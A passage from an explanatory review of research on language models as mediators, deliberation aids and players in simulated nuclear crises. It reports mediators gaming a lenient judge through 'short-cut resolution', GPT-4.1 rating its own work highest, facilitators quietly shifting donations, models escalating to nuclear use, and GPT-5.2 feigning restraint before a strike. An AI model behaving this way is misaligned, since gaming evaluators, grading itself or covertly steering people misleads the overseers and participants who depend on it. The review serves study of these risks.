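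GPT-4.1 also rated every intervention from 1 to 5 for how well it addressed the problems in the conversation. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether consensus then rose. Liu and colleagues think that stubborn parties reject even good suggestions, and that a good mediator sometimes brings hidden disagreements into the open, which lowers consensus at first. Either way, an intervention that reads well may achieve nothing, which weakens the evidence from Tan and colleagues and from the KODIS voters, who judged messages by reading them.

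A model may also favour its own work. When Liu and colleagues compared three mediators on one scenario, GPT-4.1 gave itself a rating of 4.8, compared with 3.9 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 3.8 for Claude Sonnet 4. Yet consensus rose slightly more with o4-mini (9.3 points) than with GPT-4.1 (9.0).

### A third of the gap

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and harder test. One model searched the web for real public disputes in eight areas, from healthcare to international relations, and another turned them into scenarios. DeepSeek-V3.2 then played the parties in each scenario three times without a mediator. Yun and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which the talks failed all three times, and stopped when they had 40.

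Unlike the mediators in the jersey experiment, these ones saw only the background, the topics and the conversation. They had to infer what each party wanted. Yun and colleagues scored each mediator by comparing the final consensus with and without it:

consensus gain = 100 × (consensus with mediator − consensus without) ÷ (1 − consensus without)

If the parties reach 0.4 alone and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed 0.2 of a gap of 0.6, a gain of 33, which is about what the best model achieved. The table shows each mediator's average gain and its results in four of the eight areas.

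| Mediator | All areas | Buyer and seller | Legal | International | Within an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 34 | 56 | 41 | 30 | 30 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 33 | 52 | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 32 | 53 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 31 | 51 | 21 | 34 | 27 |
| **Gemma-4-26B** | 21 | 43 | 24 | 16 | 15 |
| **Nemotron-3-120B** | 20 | 42 | 7 | 18 | 8 |
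| **Solar-Pro-3** | 20 | 42 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 16 | −8 | −1 | 18 | 8 |

Most models did best on disputes between buyers and sellers, the kind earlier tests relied on. A model that does well on the basketball jersey dispute may therefore do much worse on one between colleagues. But each area contains only five disputes, so a few unusual ones could change its score a lot.

Yun and colleagues cite AgentMediation, an earlier simulation of civil disputes built for legal research, among tests in which the parties resolved 80–90% of disputes. Their own results were much less favorable, but the findings are compatible because the tests differed. Those they cite each covered one kind of dispute and didn't vary the parties' circumstances as SoCRATES does. Yun and colleagues also discarded every dispute that the parties could settle alone.

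Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B responded fastest when consensus fell, but they ranked in the bottom two because they intervened so often and to so little effect. The best time to intervene depended on the dispute. Early interventions, made before positions had hardened, helped most when the parties were angry or competitive. Later ones worked better when there were three parties or a long history, perhaps because a summary is more useful after the parties have said more.

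Yun and colleagues also changed one feature of the disputes at a time. Every mediator did worse when both parties were easily provoked, when they were competitive and, more surprisingly, when they were accommodating. The result for accommodating parties may come partly from the scoring formula. If two accommodating parties reach 0.9 alone and 0.85 with a mediator, the mediator has done slight harm, but its score is −50 because the remaining gap was so small.

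Scores were also lower when the parties had Korean or Chinese profiles than when they had American ones. The profiles summarized national scores on a standard set of cultural values, and all the conversations were in English. The result is a reason for concern about bias, but it comes from DeepSeek's simulations of Korean and Chinese people, and real people from those countries might respond differently.

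The scoring is better than in PROMEDIATE. The judge reads the finished conversation and rates each topic only at the turns where the parties discuss it, whereas PROMEDIATE rates every topic after every turn. Two experts rated 1,844 short exchanges, and the judge's scores correlated 0.82 with theirs, compared with 0.37 for PROMEDIATE's method. A non-expert's ratings correlated only 0.33 with the experts', which is another reason to be cautious about studies that rely on untrained raters. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties, judged the results and competed as one of the mediators, so a mediator that persuades the simulated parties may not persuade people.

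The two leading models were small, cheap versions of their makers' products. Yun and colleagues used the full GPT-5.4 to write the scenarios but did not test it as a mediator. The "third of the gap" result therefore applies to the lighter models of early 2026 and may underestimate what the strongest models can do.

### Settlements that come too soon

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 972 real Chinese mediation cases from 15 published books, including quarrels between neighbours, unpaid wages and divorces. Language models turned each case into a structured conversation without changing the facts or the applicable law. In the test, models played the parties, and another model decided when they had resolved the dispute.

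Chinese mediators are often more active than the neutral listener Westermann and colleagues had in mind. Wei and colleagues list 11 strategies from the field, including appealing to both law and morality, asking a friend of one party to help, and being deliberately vague about who was right. A model that scores well on this test might seem pushy to a Canadian mediator.

Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether a mediator changed anyone's mind, as well as whether the talks ended in agreement. They sorted the parties' behaviour into four ordered states, based on a psychological theory in which people change their behaviour in stages. They score each case by the average number of states its parties move up, then average the scores over all cases. If Jane moves from the first state to the third and John stays in the second, their case scores 1.

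| Mediator | Disputes resolved | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategies chosen at random** | 68% | 0.77 |
| **Fuzi-Mingcha, a legal model** | 62% | 0.46 |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 85% | 0.82 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B with AI feedback on its strategy** | 77% | 1.09 |
| **ProMediAgent, trained on the cases** | 91% | 0.99 |

A mediator that picked its strategies at random still resolved two thirds of the disputes. Either the simulated parties or the model that declared disputes resolved was easy to satisfy. Wei and colleagues found evidence that the model was. Some mediators learned to exploit this through what the researchers call "short-cut resolution", hurrying the parties into a superficial agreement before anyone had dealt with all their claims. The quick settlement counts as a success, but the parties' behaviour has changed less.

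The final stage of ProMediAgent's training rewarded resolving disputes, regardless of the parties' states. Over that stage, the share of disputes it resolved rose from 77% to 91%, but the average shift rose only from 0.97 to 0.99.

The shift measure agreed fairly well with human judgment. Eight experienced mediators read a sample of the conversations and decided which disputes the parties had really resolved, and the measure's correlation with their verdicts was 0.74. However, the models tested were small or old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs to the generation before GPT-4, and most of the others had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, a fraction of the size of leading models.

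### Flame wars on Reddit

People in online arguments, unlike those in a refund dispute, often want only to win. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 737 hostile Reddit threads about subjects such as religion, sport and parenting. For each thread, the models had to assess whose claims were unfair and what had provoked people ("judgment"), and write a message to calm the argument ("steering").

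Three large models proposed standards for a good intervention in each thread, people checked the standards, and a small Llama model scored the results from 1 to 10. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 8.41, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had the lowest, 7.81. Li and colleagues conclude that commercial models clearly beat open ones. But all the averages fall within 0.6 points of each other, so the scores may mostly reflect fluent, polite writing, which every model produces.

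Li and colleagues also simulated how the users would reply. The rate of hostile words varied from 25 to 40 depending on the mediator, but argumentativeness hardly varied, from 6.0 to 6.4. They interpret this to mean that mediation calmed the tone without much reducing disagreement. That may be right, but their published figures compare the mediators only with one another, not with the original threads, so readers can't tell how much any mediator helped.

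The researchers then compared the models' messages with interventions that people had written for other online conflicts. The models' messages were longer, harder to read, and contained fewer questions. The human writers more often addressed someone as "you", which can sound accusing, while the models tended to use neutral wording. A long, impartial message may score well with a judge that has to read it, but an angry Reddit user can ignore it.

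### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Many disputes involve both questions of fact and questions about what people owe each other, and a mediator has to work out which kind is preventing agreement. In a dispute over a jersey sold online, a saved copy of the page would show whether the listing described the jersey correctly, but no document can settle whether the seller should refund a buyer who misread it. If the mediator mistakes a disagreement about values for one about facts, it will keep supplying information that changes nobody's mind. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will ask both sides to respect each other's point of view when one of them is wrong about what the listing said.

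None of these tests reports how well models distinguish misunderstandings from disagreements about values. The jersey experiments listed "miscommunication" among the reasons to step in, but had no separate category for parties who understand each other and disagree about what is fair. PROMEDIATE groups differences of belief, interpretation and framing into one category. A model could confuse facts with values throughout a conversation and still score highly for tone, timing and suggestions.

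In an example from Tan and colleagues, one person asks another to take down a picture of them from social media, and the other refuses and mocks them. GPT-4o suggested that the second person post a different picture that both would find funny. The evaluator preferred this to the human's message, which told the second person to delete the picture because keeping it up without consent was illegal.

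The human issued a ruling, which a mediator has no authority to do. But GPT-4o treated a complaint about consent as a difference in taste. A better mediator might have begun by asking whether the person in the picture had ever agreed to its being posted. If not, the two sides could then have discussed whether anyone should need permission.

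## Can AI help divided groups find common ground?

No document can settle a group's disagreement about values, but a mediator can try to write a statement that most of the group would accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe a system they trained at Google DeepMind to do this. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. They ran their experiments in 2023 with Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so their results are a starting point and don't show what current models can do.

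### How the Habermas Machine works

Suppose five people disagree about whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16, one of the questions in the experiments. The process takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, which averages 65 words.
2. A language model reads all five opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, given what that person wrote.
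4. The program counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winning statements.
5. The five people rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of it. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the group ranks those.
7. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

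The smaller model is called a reward model. It learned from the rankings of earlier participants, and it gives each statement a score for each person. The difference between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer one statement to the other:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73%.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, must handle statements that are nearly identical. Suppose three statements favour lowering the voting age, in slightly different words, and a fourth opposes it. Three people each like a different version best, and two like the fourth statement best. If everyone had one vote, the fourth would win with two votes to one for each of the others, although most of the group prefers any of the other three. The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. Each of the similar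 versions beats the fourth by three votes to two, so one of them wins.

### Did groups agree more?

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and appointed one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group liked best, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (an average of 126 words versus 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

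Another 155 people, who had not taken part, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's lead over these amateurs was therefore modest, and Tessler and colleagues see more promise in its speed, since it needed seconds and the mediators needed several minutes.

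Critiques improved the statements. In three sets of experiments, participants chose the revised version 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine didn't always receive them. Participants ranked the revised statements higher when the machine had received the critiques.

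Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their positions before and after the session. They measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the larger side in a group of five raises the score by 40, so the average gain is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. In one set of experiments, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

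Agreement did not change in 75 other groups, where participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. But Tessler and colleagues saw a similar move towards agreement in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that the benefit may come from having a mediator hear each person privately and then propose a text, rather than from anything special about AI. They took the second measurement straight after the session, so it is unknown how long the changes lasted.

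The final test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement within groups rose as before, and on five questions the groups tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

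A biased machine that pushed every group the same way might have produced similar results. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further when the machine's statements leaned towards one side, and found no significant link. That is reassuring, but the assembly had no comparison groups that discussed the same questions without the machine, and it left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear.

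### Minority views

A mediator could raise agreement just by siding with the majority. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used software to convert each opinion and group statement into 768 numbers representing its meaning. They used these numbers to place each text on a line between "yes" and "no" to the question, and calculated how much weight each group statement gave to the minority.

People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a matching weight of 0.29. The revised statements gave them a weight of 0.36, so the critiques moved the text towards the people who had objected to it.

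The participants themselves, however, more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29–32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20–26%. The measure is also rough, since an opinion's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. It covers only which side a statement favours, so it would not detect a statement that gave the minority's conclusion full weight but left out all their reasons for it.

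### Approval as a training target

Tessler and colleagues trained both models on approval. They used participants' rankings to train the reward model to select statements, and they trained the larger model to write statements using examples that earlier participants had rated highly. With this training, the small system did better in one comparison than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model that had only received instructions.

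But people may approve of a statement because it is vague rather than because it expresses what they share. The length of a statement also affected participants' rankings, so a model trained on those rankings may learn to write more than it needs to. Approval also doesn't make a statement true. The machine can't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues accept that a group with ill-informed opinions may get an ill-informed statement.

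Training on approval also gives participants a reason to exaggerate. Because critiques move the statement closer to the objectors' views, someone with a mild objection might get a statement they prefer by writing an angry one. Anna and Ben had a similar reason to misreport their points when they divided the vineyard and the wine. The experiments provide little evidence about this risk, because no law depended on the result and participants had little to gain from manipulating it. Tessler and colleagues say that the process needs people who contribute in good faith.

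Designers also have to decide whose approval counts. The machine's voting rule gives each person equal weight, so four people can choose a statement that the fifth rejects. This may be acceptable in a discussion of the voting age, but it would be a poor rule for a peace process in which one side had brought more people.

### When people talk to each other

The Habermas Machine keeps participants apart. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, instead tested language models that join a live conversation, so it is not a replication of the 2024 experiments.

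Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation among three charities, with $7,200 in real money at stake across the whole project. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups each held three discussions. One discussion had no facilitator. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised what people had said. In the third, the model asked questions and intervened when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing before they had given any reasons.

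Neither kind of facilitator significantly increased agreement. Groups typically scored about 91 out of 100 after their first discussion, which left little room for improvement. They also knew that closer agreement would give their choice more influence over the real donation, so they had a reason to agree with or without help.

Participants nevertheless preferred to have a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts did not support this. The three people's shares of the conversation were no more equal than before, and they wrote 14 messages per discussion instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues warn that models trained on people's preferences may learn to seem helpful without improving the result.

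The facilitators also changed where some of the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when the facilitator asked questions, and 3.8 points less when it summarised, than when they had no facilitator. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Based on the transcripts, they suspect that the facilitators made unusual proposals look more serious by repeating them. A group might not notice this influence, because a summary seems neutral.

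### Dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes an attempt to use language models during a war. From April to July 2024, the researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups whose members had grown more distrustful of one another since the attack of 7 October 2023.

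The participants came from three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Each group first held its own dialogue in its own language. About 100 people took part in these separate dialogues, and about 120 in the joint one that followed.

The separate dialogues were meant to build trust. Participants listed "red lines", things they would not do and things they would not accept from the other side. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and the Israeli Jews had independently said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers shared such matches with everyone before the joint dialogue. Konya and colleagues compare this approach to GRIT, Osgood's plan for reducing tension through small announced concessions.

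The Israeli Jews' red line against justifying the 7 October attack needed more work, because some people worried that it would prevent anyone from discussing why the attack had happened. Israeli and Palestinian organisers talked this through without a language model and arrived at a distinction that both could accept. People could explain the attack by describing its causes, but they could not justify it by claiming that it was morally right.

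In the joint dialogue, participants anonymously wrote answers to open questions and voted on a sample of one another's answers. Software predicted the votes they had not cast. The organisers then looked for statements with support on every side, and ranked each one by its level of agreement in whichever group liked it least. The example below shows how this differs from an ordinary vote when one group has 80 members and the other has 20:

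| | Agreement in the group of 80 | Agreement in the group of 20 | Agreement overall | Lowest agreement in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement A** | 95% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| **Statement B** | 75% | 70% | 74% | 70% |

Statement A wins an ordinary vote, but B wins under the organisers' rule. A side can't gain anything by bringing more people.

This rule can be too strict when there are many small subgroups, because one wrong prediction about one of them can eliminate a good statement. Konya and colleagues therefore also used a method from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that shows users' corrections to posts only when people who usually disagree both find them helpful. The method treats each vote as a sum:

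vote ≈ average + voter's tendency to agree + statement's general appeal + (voter's position × statement's slant)

The last term accounts for support that comes from one side only. The organisers looked for statements with high general appeal and little slant.

GPT-4 then combined the selected statements into a short list, keeping the participants' own wording where it could. This took a few hours, whereas negotiating the wording among several parties can take months. Language experts and representatives of each side reviewed the list, and all participants voted on it. The final vote involved no predictions, so a mistake by the software could count as agreement only if people voted for it.

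The participants approved five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. These are some of the ten:

| Statement | Lowest agreement in any group |
|---|---|
| **Both peoples have a right to self-determination** | 96% |
| **An international coalition should help rebuild Gaza** | 93% |
| **An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages** | 92% |
| **World leaders should recognise both sides' trauma** | 90% |
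| **The occupation and the expansion of settlements should end** | 84% |

The ceasefire and hostage release came first among the demands by a wide margin. The alliance planned to use the statements in its work with governments and the media.

These figures show agreement among volunteers who all already worked for peace, not among Israelis and Palestinians in general. The dialogues did not include officials, fighters or people who reject dialogue, and anyone without reliable internet access would have struggled to join. Konya and colleagues say that phone surveys and in-person interviews could bring people in refugee camps and rural communities into a future final vote.

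It is also hard to say how much the process achieved, because it had no comparison group and peacebuilders might have agreed on most of these statements anyway. The organisers published only some of the results, partly to prevent anyone from using the rest to cause division, so readers can't see which proposals failed. Konya and colleagues point out that many people at the time doubted that a joint dialogue would work at all.

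Ranking by agreement also favours abstract statements, since people agree on them more easily than on specific ones. Nearly everyone supported self-determination for both peoples, but the statement leaves open where a border would run or who would govern Jerusalem. Konya and colleagues want future systems to measure how concrete a statement is as well as how many people accept it. A language model could also propose new compromises, as the Habermas Machine does, instead of only combining what participants have already said.

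### Is this deliberation?

Some critics argue that the Habermas Machine leaves out most of what makes deliberation valuable. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that its participants never meet. People who argue face to face may learn why a question matters to someone else and come to respect or trust an opponent. The 2024 experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants' attitudes to one another had changed. Sætra worries that the machine may find compromise wording without easing the underlying tension.

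Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, adds that the process reduces people to writing and rating opinions, without answering one another's arguments or deciding what to discuss. A language model drafted the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández also thinks the design places too much value on agreement. A group may sometimes do better to bring a disagreement into the open, as the tenants with the broken heating might have done by continuing their rent strike.

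The Habermas Machine's name is in dispute. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. On this reading, a system that maximises agreement may conflict with the theory that inspired it.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that a group statement can record both agreement and disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. Privacy also prevents confident speakers from dominating and means nobody has to fit in with their friends. They accept that participants lose the chance to form relationships, and recommend using the machine only as part of a larger process.

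This is a good answer for a public consultation, where the aim is to learn what people could accept. It is weaker for neighbours or former enemies, who must live with one another after approving a text. Reading opinions did not by itself reduce division, but that doesn't settle the matter, because readers can't question the people who wrote them.

The people most in conflict may also stay away from AI-led deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics decline to take part, no voting rule can correct for their missing views, and the AI may find common ground only among people who trust it.

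### Larger groups and AI representatives

The strongest argument for automation is that human mediators can't work with thousands of people. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five, but they note that newer models can read a thousand opinions at once. In the later *Habermolt* (2026), Tessler and others ask whether AI could ease a conflict identified by the political scientist James Fishkin. He argues that a democratic process can't easily include everyone, give them equal influence and have them think carefully, all at the same time. For example, a referendum includes everyone equally but requires no discussion, and the careful discussion in a citizens' assembly involves few people.

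The machine's designers have suggested dividing a thousand people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, combine the statements from ten tables at a time, and then combine the ten results. Participants could check the text at every stage. But if each table's statement included only the majority view, an opinion held by three in ten people could be left out at all 100 tables and never reach the second stage. The designers also recognise that seeking approval from a very large group may produce short, bland statements.

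Participants would still have to read, write and return as the discussion continued. *Habermolt* identifies this demand on their attention as the remaining limit and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gives a reason to be careful. Shao replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, replacing each person with an AI agent that started from that person's original answer. In two comparisons designed to treat people and agents alike, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. Consensus among the agents also did not indicate whether a group had found the right answer.

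Shao's agents worked on a logic puzzle rather than a political dispute, and each had only one answer from the person it represented. An agent with more information about that person might keep to their position for longer. But people who send agents to deliberate for them need a way to check whether they would have agreed themselves. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders had one, because the final vote counted only votes that people had actually cast.

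## Do AI systems calm or inflame international crises?

Governments in a crisis may not want peace, unlike the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders who let a language model combine their statements. Some of their officials now use language models too. A model's effect on a crisis depends partly on its role. It can play a belligerent, choosing a state's moves to try to win. It can also advise a belligerent's leaders, who make the decisions, or mediate between two states.

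Researchers have tested models as belligerents and as advisers in nuclear crises, and many escalated readily. There is little evidence on how models mediate between states beyond the five simulated international disputes in SoCRATES. A model that plays one side aggressively in a game may behave differently as a neutral mediator.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run simulated nations for 14 days and saw sudden, unpredictable escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave three newer models a longer and more detailed crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with more and better nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played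 itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced its intended move and then chose a move, which could differ from the one it announced. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. Nuclear moves had a 5–15% chance of an accident that replaced the move with a more severe one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

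The models chose from 30 moves. They saw a description of each, but not its place on the ladder.

| Type of move | Number of options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Concessions** | 8 | Cease military activity and propose a ceasefire |
| **Return to pre-crisis positions** | 1 | All forces go back to where they started |
| **Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure** | 11 | Sanctions or air strikes |
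| **Nuclear signals, threats and limited use** | 5 | One tactical strike on a military target |
| **Nuclear campaign** | 4 | Several tactical strikes, or a threat to destroy cities |
| **Strategic nuclear war** | 1 | Attack on the capital and population centres |

Each model took one side of a game 14 times. The next table shows how often it reached each level or went beyond it.

| | Nuclear signal | Limited nuclear use | Threat to cities | Strategic nuclear war |
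|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The table includes the effects of accidents. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear move. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. The "limited nuclear use" column also counts every move higher on the escalation ladder. Two of those moves are threats, so the column may overstate how often the models fired a nuclear weapon.

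Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. After 268 nuclear-level moves, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time.

### The eight unused options

The two sides made about 650 choices, and no model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The concessions ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and included proposing a ceasefire. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times (6.9% of choices). Otherwise, models de-escalated only by choosing a less aggressive move, such as a conventional attack after a nuclear threat.

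Payne suggests that models may learn in training to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design of the game is another possible explanation. The side with the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. A leader who proposed a ceasefire while the other attacked would therefore have lost ground, and the other leader had no way to accept the proposal under the rules. A game could end in conquest, surrender or mutual destruction, or when time ran out, but not in a settlement.

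The instructions also discouraged de-escalation. In one scenario, they included a warning that allies would defect if a leader backed down. A programme of small concessions like Osgood's GRIT had little chance of success under these conditions.

Still, the scoring can't fully explain the models' choices. No model tried a symbolic gesture, even though it would have meant losing barely more territory than returning to the pre-crisis positions.

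### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 seemed peaceful only in games without deadlines. In these open-ended games, which could last 40 turns, it lost all four of its games against other models and reached limited nuclear use in 17% of its appearances. With deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight games and reached limited nuclear use every time. Claude did worse under deadlines, winning two of six games, compared with all six of its open-ended games.

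In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over the first 18 turns. On turn 19 it chose several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident escalated them to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened.

The deadlines came with different stories, so they may not be the only cause. Two of the four deadline scenarios included warnings that the state or its government faced destruction, one of which read "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a 15-turn race for mineral deposits, where the threat was economic and whoever held more territory at the deadline took everything.

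Simpler games have produced similar results. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models chose each round to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Under the ordinary rules, 65% of games ended in conflict, compared with 100% when the game had a fixed length.

Game theory predicts this result. In the last round, attacking puts no future cooperation at risk. If each side expects an attack in the last round, it has a reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the first. A mediator who sets a deadline to speed up talks should therefore avoid leaving the losing side with nothing once the deadline passes.

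### Models as advisers

Leaders decide what their government does, but a model that advises them can influence which options they take seriously. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. It varied which real state was making the decision and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

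Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and the version of Claude in this test never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8–22% of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that such advice could help make nuclear threats seem normal.

The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others, so an official who asked the same question twice could get opposite advice.

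The advice also varied by state. Averaged over all models, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited them. A quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

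A model that is cautious in a crisis may still advise against international agreements. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but it advised against cooperating with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini did so about 70% of the time.

However, the arms-control questions allowed only two answers, to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation on certain conditions. A mediator could work with such proposals, but the original two options left no room for them. The fixed list of moves in Payne's game may also have hidden some willingness to bargain.

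### Instructions that change the outcome

If escalation depends on how people set up a model, changing the setup may reduce it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the game by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small open model, playing all eight nations. They scored each move from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Under the standard settings, the average score was 6.37.

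The most effective change was asking each nation to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted. This lowered the score by 57% and reduced nuclear moves from roughly six across ten games to none. Asking each nation to weigh its aims against the risk of provoking others lowered the score by 28%, while providing a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter also lowered the score by 48% by reducing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to almost 0.

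Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Ten games per setting with one small model is limited evidence for that conclusion, and tension still rose during the games, though less than before.

A more serious limitation is that all eight nations received the same calming instruction, and the researchers didn't measure whether any nation achieved its aims. In a real crisis, one government could tell its model to de-escalate while its rival told another to win. The restrained side could then fare badly. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 held back and lost every game against another model. A low temperature won't always help either, because it makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, and that answer may not be peaceful.

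The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. In a version where the state would win even without launching, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese, while Gemini Pro 3.1's rate dropped from 53% to 13%.

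A further test separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. When the question was in English, Claude Sonnet launched 93% of the time if told to reason in English and 37% of the time if told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons contains more about their victims, and that models learn this in training, but nobody outside the companies can check this against the training data.

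Five other models recommended a launch in most runs regardless of language, so reasoning in Japanese is not a general safeguard. The test also shows that a seemingly harmless instruction can make a launch more likely. Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of English runs at first, and in 93% after Touchent told it to write out its analysis in English.

### What do war games predict?

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results. In Jensen and colleagues' study, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. As an adviser in Touchent's game, it recommended a launch in 93–100% of runs. In Payne's study, where it played one side of the conflict, it reached limited nuclear use in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games and in all of its appearances in games with a deadline. A figure from one war game therefore cannot describe how the model would behave in a real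 crisis.

Some of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues report the rate per answer, while Payne counts every game in which a model reached the threshold at least once. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn, it would do so at least once in about 27% of games of average length. GPT-5.2's overall figure in Payne's study was 64%, so the number of turns explains only part of the difference.

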